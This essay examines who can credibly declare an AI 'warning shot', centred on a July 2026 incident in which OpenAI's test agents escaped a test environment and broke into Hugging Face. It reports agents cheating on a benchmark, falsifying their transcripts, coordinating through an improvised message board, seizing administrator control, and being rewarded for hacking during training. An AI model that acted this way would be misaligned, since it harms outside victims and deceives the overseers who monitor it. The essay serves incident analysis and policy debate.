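# Who can credibly declare that an AI warning shot has occurred

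## What does it mean to declare an AI warning shot?

An AI warning shot is an event that reveals a grave danger from artificial intelligence while there is still time to act on it. The metaphor comes from the military, where a soldier at a checkpoint may fire wide of an approaching car to make the driver stop before the next shot. People in AI policy have placed a good deal of hope in such events. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) recall that some security experts thought governments would act only after a real incident, a "Three Mile Island for AI".

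On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the next day, when Kahn and Forlini were writing, Peter Wallich, who used to work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, had said "I consider this a clear warning shot." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, had said it should be a wake-up call. Both know the subject well, but they were giving personal opinions. No institution has the recognised job of declaring on the record that a warning shot has happened and answering for the call if it turns out wrong.

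A declaration is a public statement by a named body that an event occurred and that it meets a stated standard of seriousness. Several kinds of body could attempt one: AI companies, which hold the records; outside evaluators such as the research organisation METR, which have the skills; governments, which have legal powers; and incident databases, which collect reports from many sources. Whether anyone should believe them depends partly on what they would be declaring, and the terms used for such events have different meanings.

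### Shots, signs, alarms and disasters

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of cases from the history of technology, lists the rival terms and notes that people use them inconsistently. It takes its definition of a warning shot from the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Under that definition, a warning shot is a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) by making people more worried about later catastrophes. The EA Forum uses "warning sign" more broadly, for any event that raises concern about an existential risk, even if it harms no one. Its entry gives a catastrophic failure by an AI system and the publication of an exceptionally persuasive book as plausible examples.

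The experts who spoke up in July 2026 cannot have meant "warning shot" in the demanding sense. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes the attack as requiring an emergency response from Hugging Face's security team but doing no major damage. Its concern is what the same agents might have done to a less secure and more critical target, such as a bank or a hospital. That makes the incident a near miss, an event that caused little harm but could have caused much more under slightly different conditions.

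Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, goes further and defines a warning shot as harmless. If troops fire at a car and kill the people inside, people report it as a shooting, not a deadly warning shot. By this definition Chernobyl was a disaster rather than a warning shot, but AI Impacts lists it as a warning sign, partly because it led to two new treaties on nuclear accidents. It seems better to leave harm out of the definition, because an event can warn of something much worse whether or not it hurts anyone. A warning shot has to reveal a danger while there is still time to do something about it.

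The term "fire alarm" has a different meaning. It comes from Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley. They had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back for fear of looking foolish. He argues that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing bell, but people leave when the bell rings because everyone then knows that everyone else has heard it. Grace (2021), who disputes the argument, summarises its claim about AI as a prediction that no future development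 will make it acceptable, instead of embarrassing, to be openly alarmed.

A declaration from a trusted body could both add evidence and give people permission to react. It could also give that permission while adding little evidence, just as a fire alarm that goes off whenever somebody burns toast will still empty the building, at least for the first few weeks.

### Gwern's circularity argument

Gwern's deeper objection is that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His example is Sydney, the persona of the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Sydney threatened to kill users or report them to the police. Someone already worried about AI could see this as hostility that Sydney's makers had never asked for. Many others found it hilarious because Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, and Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge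 of Bing, treated it as a bug. Microsoft patched it, people set Sydney's lines to music, and by the time later models began to reproduce the persona, it was no longer news.

Gwern argues that when sceptics promise to take a risk seriously after a warning shot, they are promising only to be convinced by whatever convinces them. A warning shot is by definition not a disaster, so a sceptic can always point out that nothing terrible happened. Gwern finds the same pattern in arguments about the Cold War, where one person sees a list of nearly launched weapons as a run of luck and another as proof that the danger was overblown. The pattern also appears in industrial accidents. After a steel plant explodes, investigators find earlier incidents that staff had come to accept as normal, a process known as normalisation of deviance.

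*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two further reasons for pessimism. The first is that AI developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence, even in their own minds, so there will never be "expert consensus" on what any single observation means. The second is that an AI system weak enough to fail visibly is, almost by definition, much weaker than the systems the book is about, so people can always draw some other lesson from its failure. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, the AI companies might say that the real problem was the wrong people having AI, and that they should hurry to build better defences.

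This is hard to dispute as a prediction that no event will persuade everybody, but it is too strong if it means that events persuade nobody. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the July hack as the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". It is unclear how much of the letter's support came from the incident, but the reaction was still much stronger than the reaction to Sydney.

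A declaring body can make its judgment less circular in three ways. It can publish its standard before anything happens, so that its conclusion follows from the facts and a rule written without that event in mind. It can ask sceptics to say in advance what evidence would change their minds, which Gwern says they usually fail to do. It can also keep a public list of incidents, which is harder to get used to than a series of separate fixes. One patched bug looks insignificant, and staff who have patched forty may have stopped noticing them.

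A written standard is not enough if nobody outside the company has the standing to apply it. OpenAI's safety policy, for example, defines a "critical" level of hacking ability as, roughly, the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The policy commits OpenAI to halting further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the July incident, safety experts noted that the models seemed to have reached that level. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports asking OpenAI whether the incident qualified and getting no reply.

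No institution can prove that an event was a warning shot, because the larger event it is supposed to warn of has not happened. An official declaration does not oblige anyone to agree if they reject the standard behind it or think the small event is weak evidence about the larger one.

### Four questions inside one declaration

Much of the quarrelling becomes easier to follow once a declaration is taken apart. It has to settle four things:

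- Occurrence: did the event happen as described?
- Attribution: which AI system did it, and whose system was it?
- Cause: why did the system do it? Someone may have instructed it to, a tool may have malfunctioned, or the system may have been misaligned, meaning that it pursued ends or used means that its developers and users did not intend.
- Significance: what does the event imply for future risk?

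Evidence can, in principle, settle occurrence, attribution and cause. Server logs show whether somebody broke in. An AI company's records can show which model was running and what it did. Cause is the hardest of the three to settle, and investigators may not get far with it today. *Will there be warning shots?* holds that nobody can carry out a detailed failure analysis of an AI system's mind, because developers grow these systems through training instead of designing them part by part. METR thinks investigators could make progress if they had the access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of what METR has in mind: searching the training data to see how often similar incidents occurred during training, and ablation tests, in which researchers remove parts of that data and see how the behaviour changes. METR and *Will there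 be warning shots?* disagree about how much investigators can find out, but both treat the cause as a fact about the world that better experiments would reveal.

Deciding how significant an incident is also takes judgement, as the July incident shows. METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, published a joint report on the agents' behaviour and motives. Cotra, one of the investigators, then gave a verdict in a separate essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the incident "a major warning shot" and saying it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra stated that these opinions were personal and not those of an employer or the other investigators.

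Hanania (2026) is less alarmed by the same incident. *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* grants that there are reasons for concern but compares the more alarming AI incidents to crash tests on cars without seatbelts or airbags, where the deaths of the dummies don't show that cars are inherently unsafe. The comparison has some force, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models were running under reduced safeguards. But unlike a crash test, this incident wasn't contained and damaged somebody else's property. Cotra and Hanania disagree about what the behaviour of models with weakened safeguards predicts about later models in other conditions, and the incident's logs can't settle that.

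People can still argue over a judgement, and some judgements are better than others. The economist Tyler Cowen took the modest damage in July as partly reassuring. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied by comparing it to a mild cough that is the first symptom in a patient already diagnosed with early cancer. The cough confirms the diagnosis, but its mildness is little evidence of how the disease will progress. That seems right, but it relies on knowing the usual course of the disease, and the course AI will take is still in dispute.

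The same division applies to the dismissals that Platformer collected. People who called the incident a marketing stunt were, if they meant it literally, denying that it occurred as described. Others made claims about its cause, objecting that a statistical system has no intentions or that the models were only echoing hacker stories in their training data. A person can accept either of these claims and still believe that the break-in happened, that OpenAI's models did it and that it is a bad sign.

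A mistake about an event's cause can also lead to a mistake about its significance. Buck Shlegeris, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. If so, the incident could not show that such training fails, and people who said it did would "look foolish when more evidence comes out". Shlegeris said he was guessing. Whether or not he was right, a body that announces what an event means before it knows why the event happened is risking its reputation.

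### Five tests for the body that declares

Few members of the public can inspect an AI agent's logs, so most people will have to decide whom to trust. Five tests help with that decision.

In practice, access to evidence comes first, because the other criteria count for little without it. The body needs access to the transcripts (the records of what each agent did and, often, its written reasoning), the affected systems and the people involved. Competence is the ability to make sense of that evidence. Independence means having nothing to gain from either declaring a warning shot or denying one. An AI company has reasons to hide an incident and sometimes reasons to dramatise one. A July 2026 article in Lawfare applied the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype", for warnings that also advertise the technology's power, to OpenAI, while accepting that the break-in was real and that OpenAI had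 not staged it. A campaign group may also need the event to be frightening, even if it has no financial stake.

A body has a mandate if it has a recognised right, and preferably a duty, to declare a warning shot. A mandate matters for judging whether an event was significant, because somebody has to choose the standard and the public may reasonably ask who gave them that choice. It adds no evidence about whether the event, such as a break-in, occurred. The last test is the body's track record, which is how often it has been right both when it raised an alarm and when it stayed quiet.

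### How much a declaration should change anyone's mind

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a body's track record has to cover the times it stayed silent as well as the times it raised an alarm. Suppose that rumours of AI systems escaping control are common and that 10% of them are true. Three bodies look into each rumour. An AI company discloses 30% of the real events and wrongly announces 1% of the false rumours as real. A statutory investigator, which has legal powers to demand evidence, declares 90% of the real events and 5% of the false rumours. A campaign group declares 95% of the real events and 50% of the false rumours.

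Take 1,000 rumours, of which 100 are true and 900 false. The company announces 30 of the true ones and 9 of the false ones. Of its 39 announcements, then, 30 are correct, or about 77%. It says nothing about the other 961 rumours, and 70 of those are true, or about 7%. The same arithmetic for the other two gives:

| Declaring body | Share of real events it declares | Share of non-events it declares | Chance the event is real after a declaration | Chance the event is real after silence |
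|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | 30% | 1% | 77% | 7% |
| Statutory investigator | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1% |
| Campaign group | 95% | 50% | 17% | 1% |

The company's admission is the strongest evidence in the table, stronger than the investigator's finding, because on these numbers companies almost never confess to something that did not happen. The company's silence is very weak evidence and should lower an initial estimate of 10% only to 7%. The investigator's silence is much more reassuring. The campaign group's declaration barely changes the estimate, and its silence is more informative.

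The low disclosure rate is made up, but companies plausibly do disclose too little. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, a rival AI company, praising OpenAI for publishing an account of safety problems because "there are many counter-incentives" to doing so. The assumption that companies announce only 1% of non-events is shakier. If the criti-hype complaint has some merit and the rate is 5%, belief after an announcement falls from 77% to 40%. A small loss of trust in a company's motives therefore makes its announcements much weaker evidence.

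A second declaration can also make the first more credible. If the company and the investigator both declare, and each worked from separate evidence, the chance that the event is real rises to about 98%. If the investigator declares and the company stays silent, the chance is about 59%, so a company's silence does little to discredit a competent outside finding. Both figures depend on the evidence being separate, and an investigator who has only read the company's own summary adds very little evidence.

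The calculation covers whether an event is real, and a similar one would work for attribution or cause. There is no equivalent for significance, because there is no agreed list of right answers to score anyone against.

### Established events and events that move opinion

A well-established event is one whose occurrence, attribution and cause investigators have settled with evidence that others can check. Most writing on warning shots is about a different property, whether the event changes people's minds. In August 2026 a group of writers who favour halting the development of more general AI systems set out a framework for predicting which warning shots will lead to effective action. The event must be likely to happen and must come early enough. It should be visceral, sudden and unexpected. It should turn people against further AI development, rather than only prompt more investment as some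 shocks would, and a workable policy should be ready when it comes. People must also perceive AI as the cause, though the writers say it is not critical whether AI was in fact responsible.

The framework's focus on perception suits its purpose, which is to explain what moves policymakers. Under the framework, a pandemic would probably not work as a warning shot even if someone had used AI to design the pathogen, because AI's role would be so hard to prove. Scientists have still not resolved where COVID-19 came from. A declaring body, however, has to put what AI actually caused ahead of perception. If it wrongly announces that AI caused an event, the announcement may still move policymakers, but it will ruin the body's record.

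The strength of the evidence and the size of the reaction have matched in some past cases but not in others. They matched for the ozone layer. Scientists had predicted the damage before they found it over Antarctica in 1985, aircraft measurements tied it to chlorofluorocarbons, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Mad cow disease had little to do with genetic modification, and AI Impacts rates its relevance as low, yet opposition to modified crops rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, after the disease had reached humans and Dolly the sheep had made the news. The possibility that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory remains unproven, and it has not led to significant changes in policy on risky virus research, despite the pandemic's millions of deaths.

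Recent AI incidents are examples of the remaining case, in which events are well documented but move hardly anyone. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, describes several. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. Washington's largest response was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. The details came from little-known security firms, and few people noticed. Anthropic also disclosed, deep inside a 244-page technical document, that its Mythos model had broken out of a test environment.

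The essay tentatively suggests that July went differently because the AI companies, which people treat as authorities on their own systems, stressed this time that the incidents mattered. If this is even partly correct, the companies are already doing some of the work of a recognised declaring body, which doesn't yet exist, by choosing which of their own incidents get a dedicated announcement and which go on a back page.

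## How was the Hugging Face incident publicly established?

Hugging Face, the victim of the July incident, was the first company to make it public. It did so five days before OpenAI spoke, and did not know at the time that OpenAI was involved. It took almost six weeks after that first notice for a reasonably full account to emerge, and the account changed a good deal in that time.

### Hugging Face reports a break-in

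Hugging Face published the earliest public record, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. An intruder had broken into part of its production systems, reached some internal datasets and taken several credentials (passwords and keys that give access to computer systems). Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public, but it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

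The evidence was Hugging Face's own logs of more than 17,000 events, which the company analyzed with AI. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator pasting in attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and finished in hours a job that it said would usually take days.

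In its notice, Hugging Face established that the incident had occurred about as firmly as a victim can, but only partly established who or what was responsible. It could say that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion, but not which model powered the agents or who was running them. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had broken or a downloadable one with no restrictions, and both suggestions turned out to be wrong.

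Both guesses also implied the usual kind of attacker, someone who wanted to get into Hugging Face and had set an AI system to work on it. This was a sensible assumption, because a victim's logs record the commands that reached its computers, and a criminal's agents could have sent the same ones. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that Hugging Face reported the break-in to the local police. In the first public statement about the incident's significance, Hugging Face warned other companies about hackers and told them to keep a capable AI model of their own ready for the next attack.

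### OpenAI finds the link

According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intruder had accessed its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity by agents inside its own research systems, but at first nobody connected this to the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke the credentials.

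Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials while cleaning up after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks this out as a favourite detail, and it is also the best public evidence on attribution. The two companies had kept separate records for separate reasons, and it is hard to see how these could match on specific credentials by coincidence. Anyone who distrusts OpenAI's motives for confessing can still give weight to Hugging Face's half of the evidence.

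On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its models had driven the intrusion: GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a more capable unreleased model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, provided a quote for the announcement, so Hugging Face evidently accepted the attribution.

OpenAI also gave an initial account of the cause. It said the models had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI system can exploit software flaws, and that OpenAI had reduced their usual refusals to measure their full ability. The models had then sought the test's solutions on Hugging Face's servers.

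OpenAI described these findings as preliminary, and they left a lot out. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more information. One wanted to know whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking, or whether its subagents had drifted away from the top-level agent's values. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists only that the company was still investigating. OpenAI had also called the second model "pre-release", which suggested that it would soon ship, but on 28 July the company said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release.

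Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction on 27 July, and *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary. By then, the company had recovered some of the agent's logs from an outside computer that the agent had taken over and used as a base. These gave better evidence of the motive than the logs from Hugging Face's own servers. The company concluded, "as far as we were able to infer", that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. The agent had opened only five customer datasets, and all five seemed to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test. This fits the company's conclusion, since a thief looking for something to sell would probably have opened more.

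In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach defends the vagueness of the first notice, arguing that the public account changed because the evidence changed. That seems right. Hugging Face did not name the model when it did not know which one was involved, and this made its later statements easier to believe.

### From one agent to 1,200

In July, readers could easily have pictured one culprit or two. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, described "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that two AI systems were behind the hack.

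That account changed on 5 August, when OpenAI gave a talk at Black Hat, a computer security conference. According to Willison's timeline of the talk, many agents working on separate tasks had been leaving notes for one another since May. They left the notes in a service that OpenAI ran to supply them with software, using it as a message board to share what they had found.

Figures on the incident's scale became public on 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report and three researchers working for METR and Redwood Research published theirs. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Together the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

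In this count, an agent is one run of a model on one task. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of runs, most of which never took part. The number of models stayed at two throughout, so the July and August accounts are compatible. The agents reached Hugging Face largely through the same outside base, and Hugging Face probably could not tell how many separate runs were using it.

The investigators worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, all supplied by OpenAI. They had to leave most of the reading to AI models that they describe as often unreliable, and a small fraction of the activity was missing from the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, were also partly false, because agents had made it look as though they ran one command when they had run another. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed better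 disguised ones. The counts are therefore estimates, but the error would have to be enormous for the true number of agents to be one or two rather than 700.

The outside investigation also changed the account of the cause. To pass ExploitGym, an agent has to produce a secret string, called a flag, which is supposed to prove that it broke into the target. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a universal cheat, which let them work out the flags without breaking into anything.

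However, the agents had read the research paper behind the test and believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got the flag. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day, still emphasizes agents trying to find or steal solutions. The difference is fairly small, since both reports describe cheating on a test. But it shows that the cause of the incident was less settled than its occurrence or attribution, even after both teams had read many transcripts.

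OpenAI also searched its training records for the origins of the behaviour. It found that the prototype's cheating and its probing of surrounding systems had increased during training, and that training had sometimes rewarded both. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the public has only OpenAI's word for this part of the explanation.

By September OpenAI had also changed how it classified the event. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later came to see it as driven by misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks. The same facts about the break-in had supported both descriptions.

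### When the attack began and how long it lasted

Accounts of the incident give start dates ranging from May to 11 July, mostly because they date different events. All times below are in UTC.

| What happened | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked OpenAI's own systems | 8 July | 19 July | about 11 days |
| Agents had internet access, counted up to the last action Hugging Face recovered | 8 July, 00:06 | 13 July, 14:14 | 5.6 days |
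| Agents carried out the actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction | 9 July, 02:28 | 13 July, 14:14 | 4.5 days |
| Agents were extracting data from, or operating inside, Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July, 04:38 | 13 July, 14:14 | 2.4 days |

Fortune (2026) dates the attack from 9 July, when Hugging Face's reconstruction begins. But the reconstruction includes an earlier stage, in which agents were taking over the outside computer they later used as a base. According to OpenAI's table of events, Hugging Face's servers first leaked internal data at 04:38 on 11 July, and agents ran their own commands there that afternoon.

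About 58 hours passed between 04:38 and the last action that Hugging Face recovered. This agrees with Hugging Face's statement that the agent spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure, and with the first notice, which described the intruder moving through its systems "over a weekend", since 11 July was a Saturday. Wijk and colleagues also date the start of the attack to 11 July. The attack on Hugging Face is therefore best described as lasting from 11 to 13 July, after several days of preparation.

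Most of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, according to 80,000 Hours, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. The May date in the Black Hat talk is the date of the first message board. Agents had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

### A warning shot or a failure of containment?

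Many of the people who called the incident a warning shot did so within days. Besides Wallich and Hobbhahn, the researcher Theo Bearman called it "a quintessential warning shot" in comments published by Common Dreams. Toner called it a turning point, describing it as the first cyber attack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. They relied on OpenAI's preliminary account, and the public did not yet know about the message board.

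Those who called the incident a warning shot also didn't all have the same danger in mind. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) applies the term to the threat that more capable AI systems pose to hospitals, utilities and financial firms with weak defences. People who worry about loss of control care more that no human had ordered the attack. The remedies for these dangers only partly overlap. Better defences help against both, but keeping AI models away from criminals doesn't stop a model from attacking someone during its developer's own tests.

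Platformer quotes Cotra's view that the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. This view carries more weight than the early reactions because Cotra had read the evidence as one of the three outside investigators.

In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) quotes Cotra, who found the incident "far more severe" than expected and noted that agents often wanted to help their peers or strengthen the "swarm" even when this did nothing for their own tasks. Clark, who works at Anthropic, thought this apparent selflessness would make such agents frightening opponents. *Ajeya Cotra*, Patel's interview about the investigation, has the headline quotation "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get."

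This argument depends heavily on the revelation in August that some agents sabotaged their own chances of passing the test to run experiments that would help the others. Someone who knew only OpenAI's statement of 21 July could reasonably have imagined a single over-persistent program, which would be much less worrying.

On 26 August OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, saying it showed that agents without proper safeguards could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed. This statement is the closest thing to a declaration that the incident produced, because OpenAI described the event, accepted responsibility for it and explained what danger it revealed. But OpenAI did not judge the event against a standard it had published beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell what kind of incident it would not have called a warning shot.

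Others thought the talk of rogue AI was misleading. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, said no when Scientific American asked him whether this was really an AI system running amok. ndurner's *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor at OpenAI, called the media coverage abysmal.

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) responds to a news report that executives had ignored two employees' security warnings. Marcus insists that "so-called rogue agents" do what their makers program them to do, and wants the management replaced. Marcus attributes the danger to the company but takes it seriously. The post describes the affair as the nightmare that Marcus had been warning about for three years.

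Schneier also focuses on responsibility, asking why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the main US law against hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet. A court convicted its author, Robert Morris, under the same law.

A good deal of evidence supports treating the incident as an engineering failure. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that unsolved group. OpenAI had therefore given extremely persistent agents many problems that may have been unsolvable, and no safe way to give up. It had also left its monitoring of agents' written reasoning switched off for these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging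 Face. When it later ran the test with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

These failures explain how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them, but do much less to explain why so many agents joined in. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% took part. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. A small minority refused, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the activity "clearly unethical".

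Woodward's answer is fair if running amok means malice or rebellion, because the agents seem to have been trying only to pass a test. But an event can be a warning shot without malice. The main question is how well the production safeguards would hold against more capable models, and the critics and Cotra have no shared evidence on it. OpenAI's factor of 100 comes from its own experiments on current models. It supports some optimism about products like ChatGPT, but less about research systems, where companies will sometimes want to switch the safeguards off.

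No formal government classification of the event has played a visible part in this argument. The police received a report of a crime, which is not a finding about AI. The closest thing to official recognition is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that names the incident as an example. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, two members of the US Congress, introduced it on 23 July. Naming the incident in a bill doesn't amount to investigating it, and the bill would have no legal effect unless Congress passed it.

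The bill would also require AI companies to report certain serious events, including a loss of control, but according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The July incident began inside a structured test, so OpenAI might have been able to argue that it did not have to report it to the government. The draft is dated 13 July, the day Hugging Face was shutting out the last agents.

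## Can an AI company be believed about its own incident?

Most of what the public knows about how OpenAI's agents behaved before they reached Hugging Face comes from OpenAI. An AI company has far better access to evidence about its own incident than anyone else, because it stores the transcripts, runs the monitoring and can search its training records. It also has the most to lose from what that evidence shows.

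Sometimes only the company can know that anything happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests. By the time the report was published on 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic hadn't noticed the three incidents either. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic didn't start looking until 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. A company's silence can therefore mean that nothing happened, that it is hiding something, or that it hasn't checked.

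### Reasons to hide an incident and reasons to announce it

OpenAI had good reasons to keep quiet in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the Alabama attorney general subpoenaed the company in August while investigating the incident, and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Schneier had already asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI. The company mentions in its technical report that it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers, which in American practice can help a company keep its experts' work confidential.

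To explain the cause of an incident, a company also has to explain how it trains its most advanced models, which it would rather keep from competitors. OpenAI's chart of how often its model probed its surroundings covers only "some part of training" in one training run. OpenAI may have limited the chart to protect trade secrets or for a more ordinary reason, but outsiders can't see the rest.

An incident can also delay products. On 26 August OpenAI said that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that the response had set back its research significantly. Axios reports that OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra.

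Fear of exposure was probably the main pressure on OpenAI to disclose the incident. By 20 July, Hugging Face had evidence pointing to OpenAI and had gone to the police. OpenAI went public the next day. It might have done so without that pressure, but we can't tell from this disclosure.

A legal duty to report would help, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the breach.

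The complaint that OpenAI was advertising is weaker. The company's first notice was titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which is hardly boastful. The phrase "an even more capable pre-release model", which Fortune quotes from the same notice, does sound a bit promotional, but OpenAI soon corrected it, having already stopped all use of the model. Tom's Hardware reports security veteran Jake Williams's view that any model able to do what this one did "was not fully contained in a sandbox". Customers who agreed with him would conclude that OpenAI had lost control of its product.

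The later documents could still contain exaggeration. OpenAI's technical report calls the incident the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorization, and OpenAI, which built the agents, has some interest in the incident being memorable. But Hugging Face's separate records confirm the break-in, so any exaggeration would have to be about its significance.

### The signs OpenAI had before the attack

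OpenAI's technical report and the accompanying post set out a series of warnings, beginning about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the board |
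| 27 June | An alert led responders to test agents that were using the board and moving through the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the service hosting the board | They rebuilt the service, and security tests resumed on 7 July |

Within about a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet.

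The second and third rows are hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI simply didn't know. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response still did not know that the board existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Both statements can be true, since large organisations often lose information. But a company's statement will usually reflect what its leaders knew, so "OpenAI did not know" may be accurate about them even though some of its staff did know.

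OpenAI was also slow to recognise its own agents, taking nine days from the first leak at Hugging Face. The delay counts against its competence more than its honesty. In the meantime it enquired as a worried customer, which looks much more like ignorance than a cover-up, because a company trying to hide its role would have had little reason to draw attention to itself.

OpenAI admitted more fault in its post of 26 August than in its technical report of the same day. The report says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", whereas the post says they "should have", which concedes that somebody made a mistake.

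The 5 July episode, in which OpenAI's agents took over an internal service, also shows what the company does when no outsider is involved. OpenAI told the software's developer about the flaw on 6 July, restarted the tests the next day, and published its account of the episode in August, after the Hugging Face attack. Companies don't normally announce every internal security problem, and nobody outside OpenAI had been harmed. But a declaring body would want to hear about a near miss like this one, and a public warning in early July would have come before the attack.

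### What the technical report admitted and left out

The most damaging admission is that training had sometimes rewarded methods OpenAI never intended. In one example OpenAI gave, an agent had to recreate a program without access to the original. It found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied the answer and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, which the site's interface did not allow. The agent discovered that it had administrator rights on its machine, used them to change the time and was also rewarded.

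Neither task was about hacking. This makes the examples more worrying, because they suggest the habit came from ordinary training rather than the security tests.

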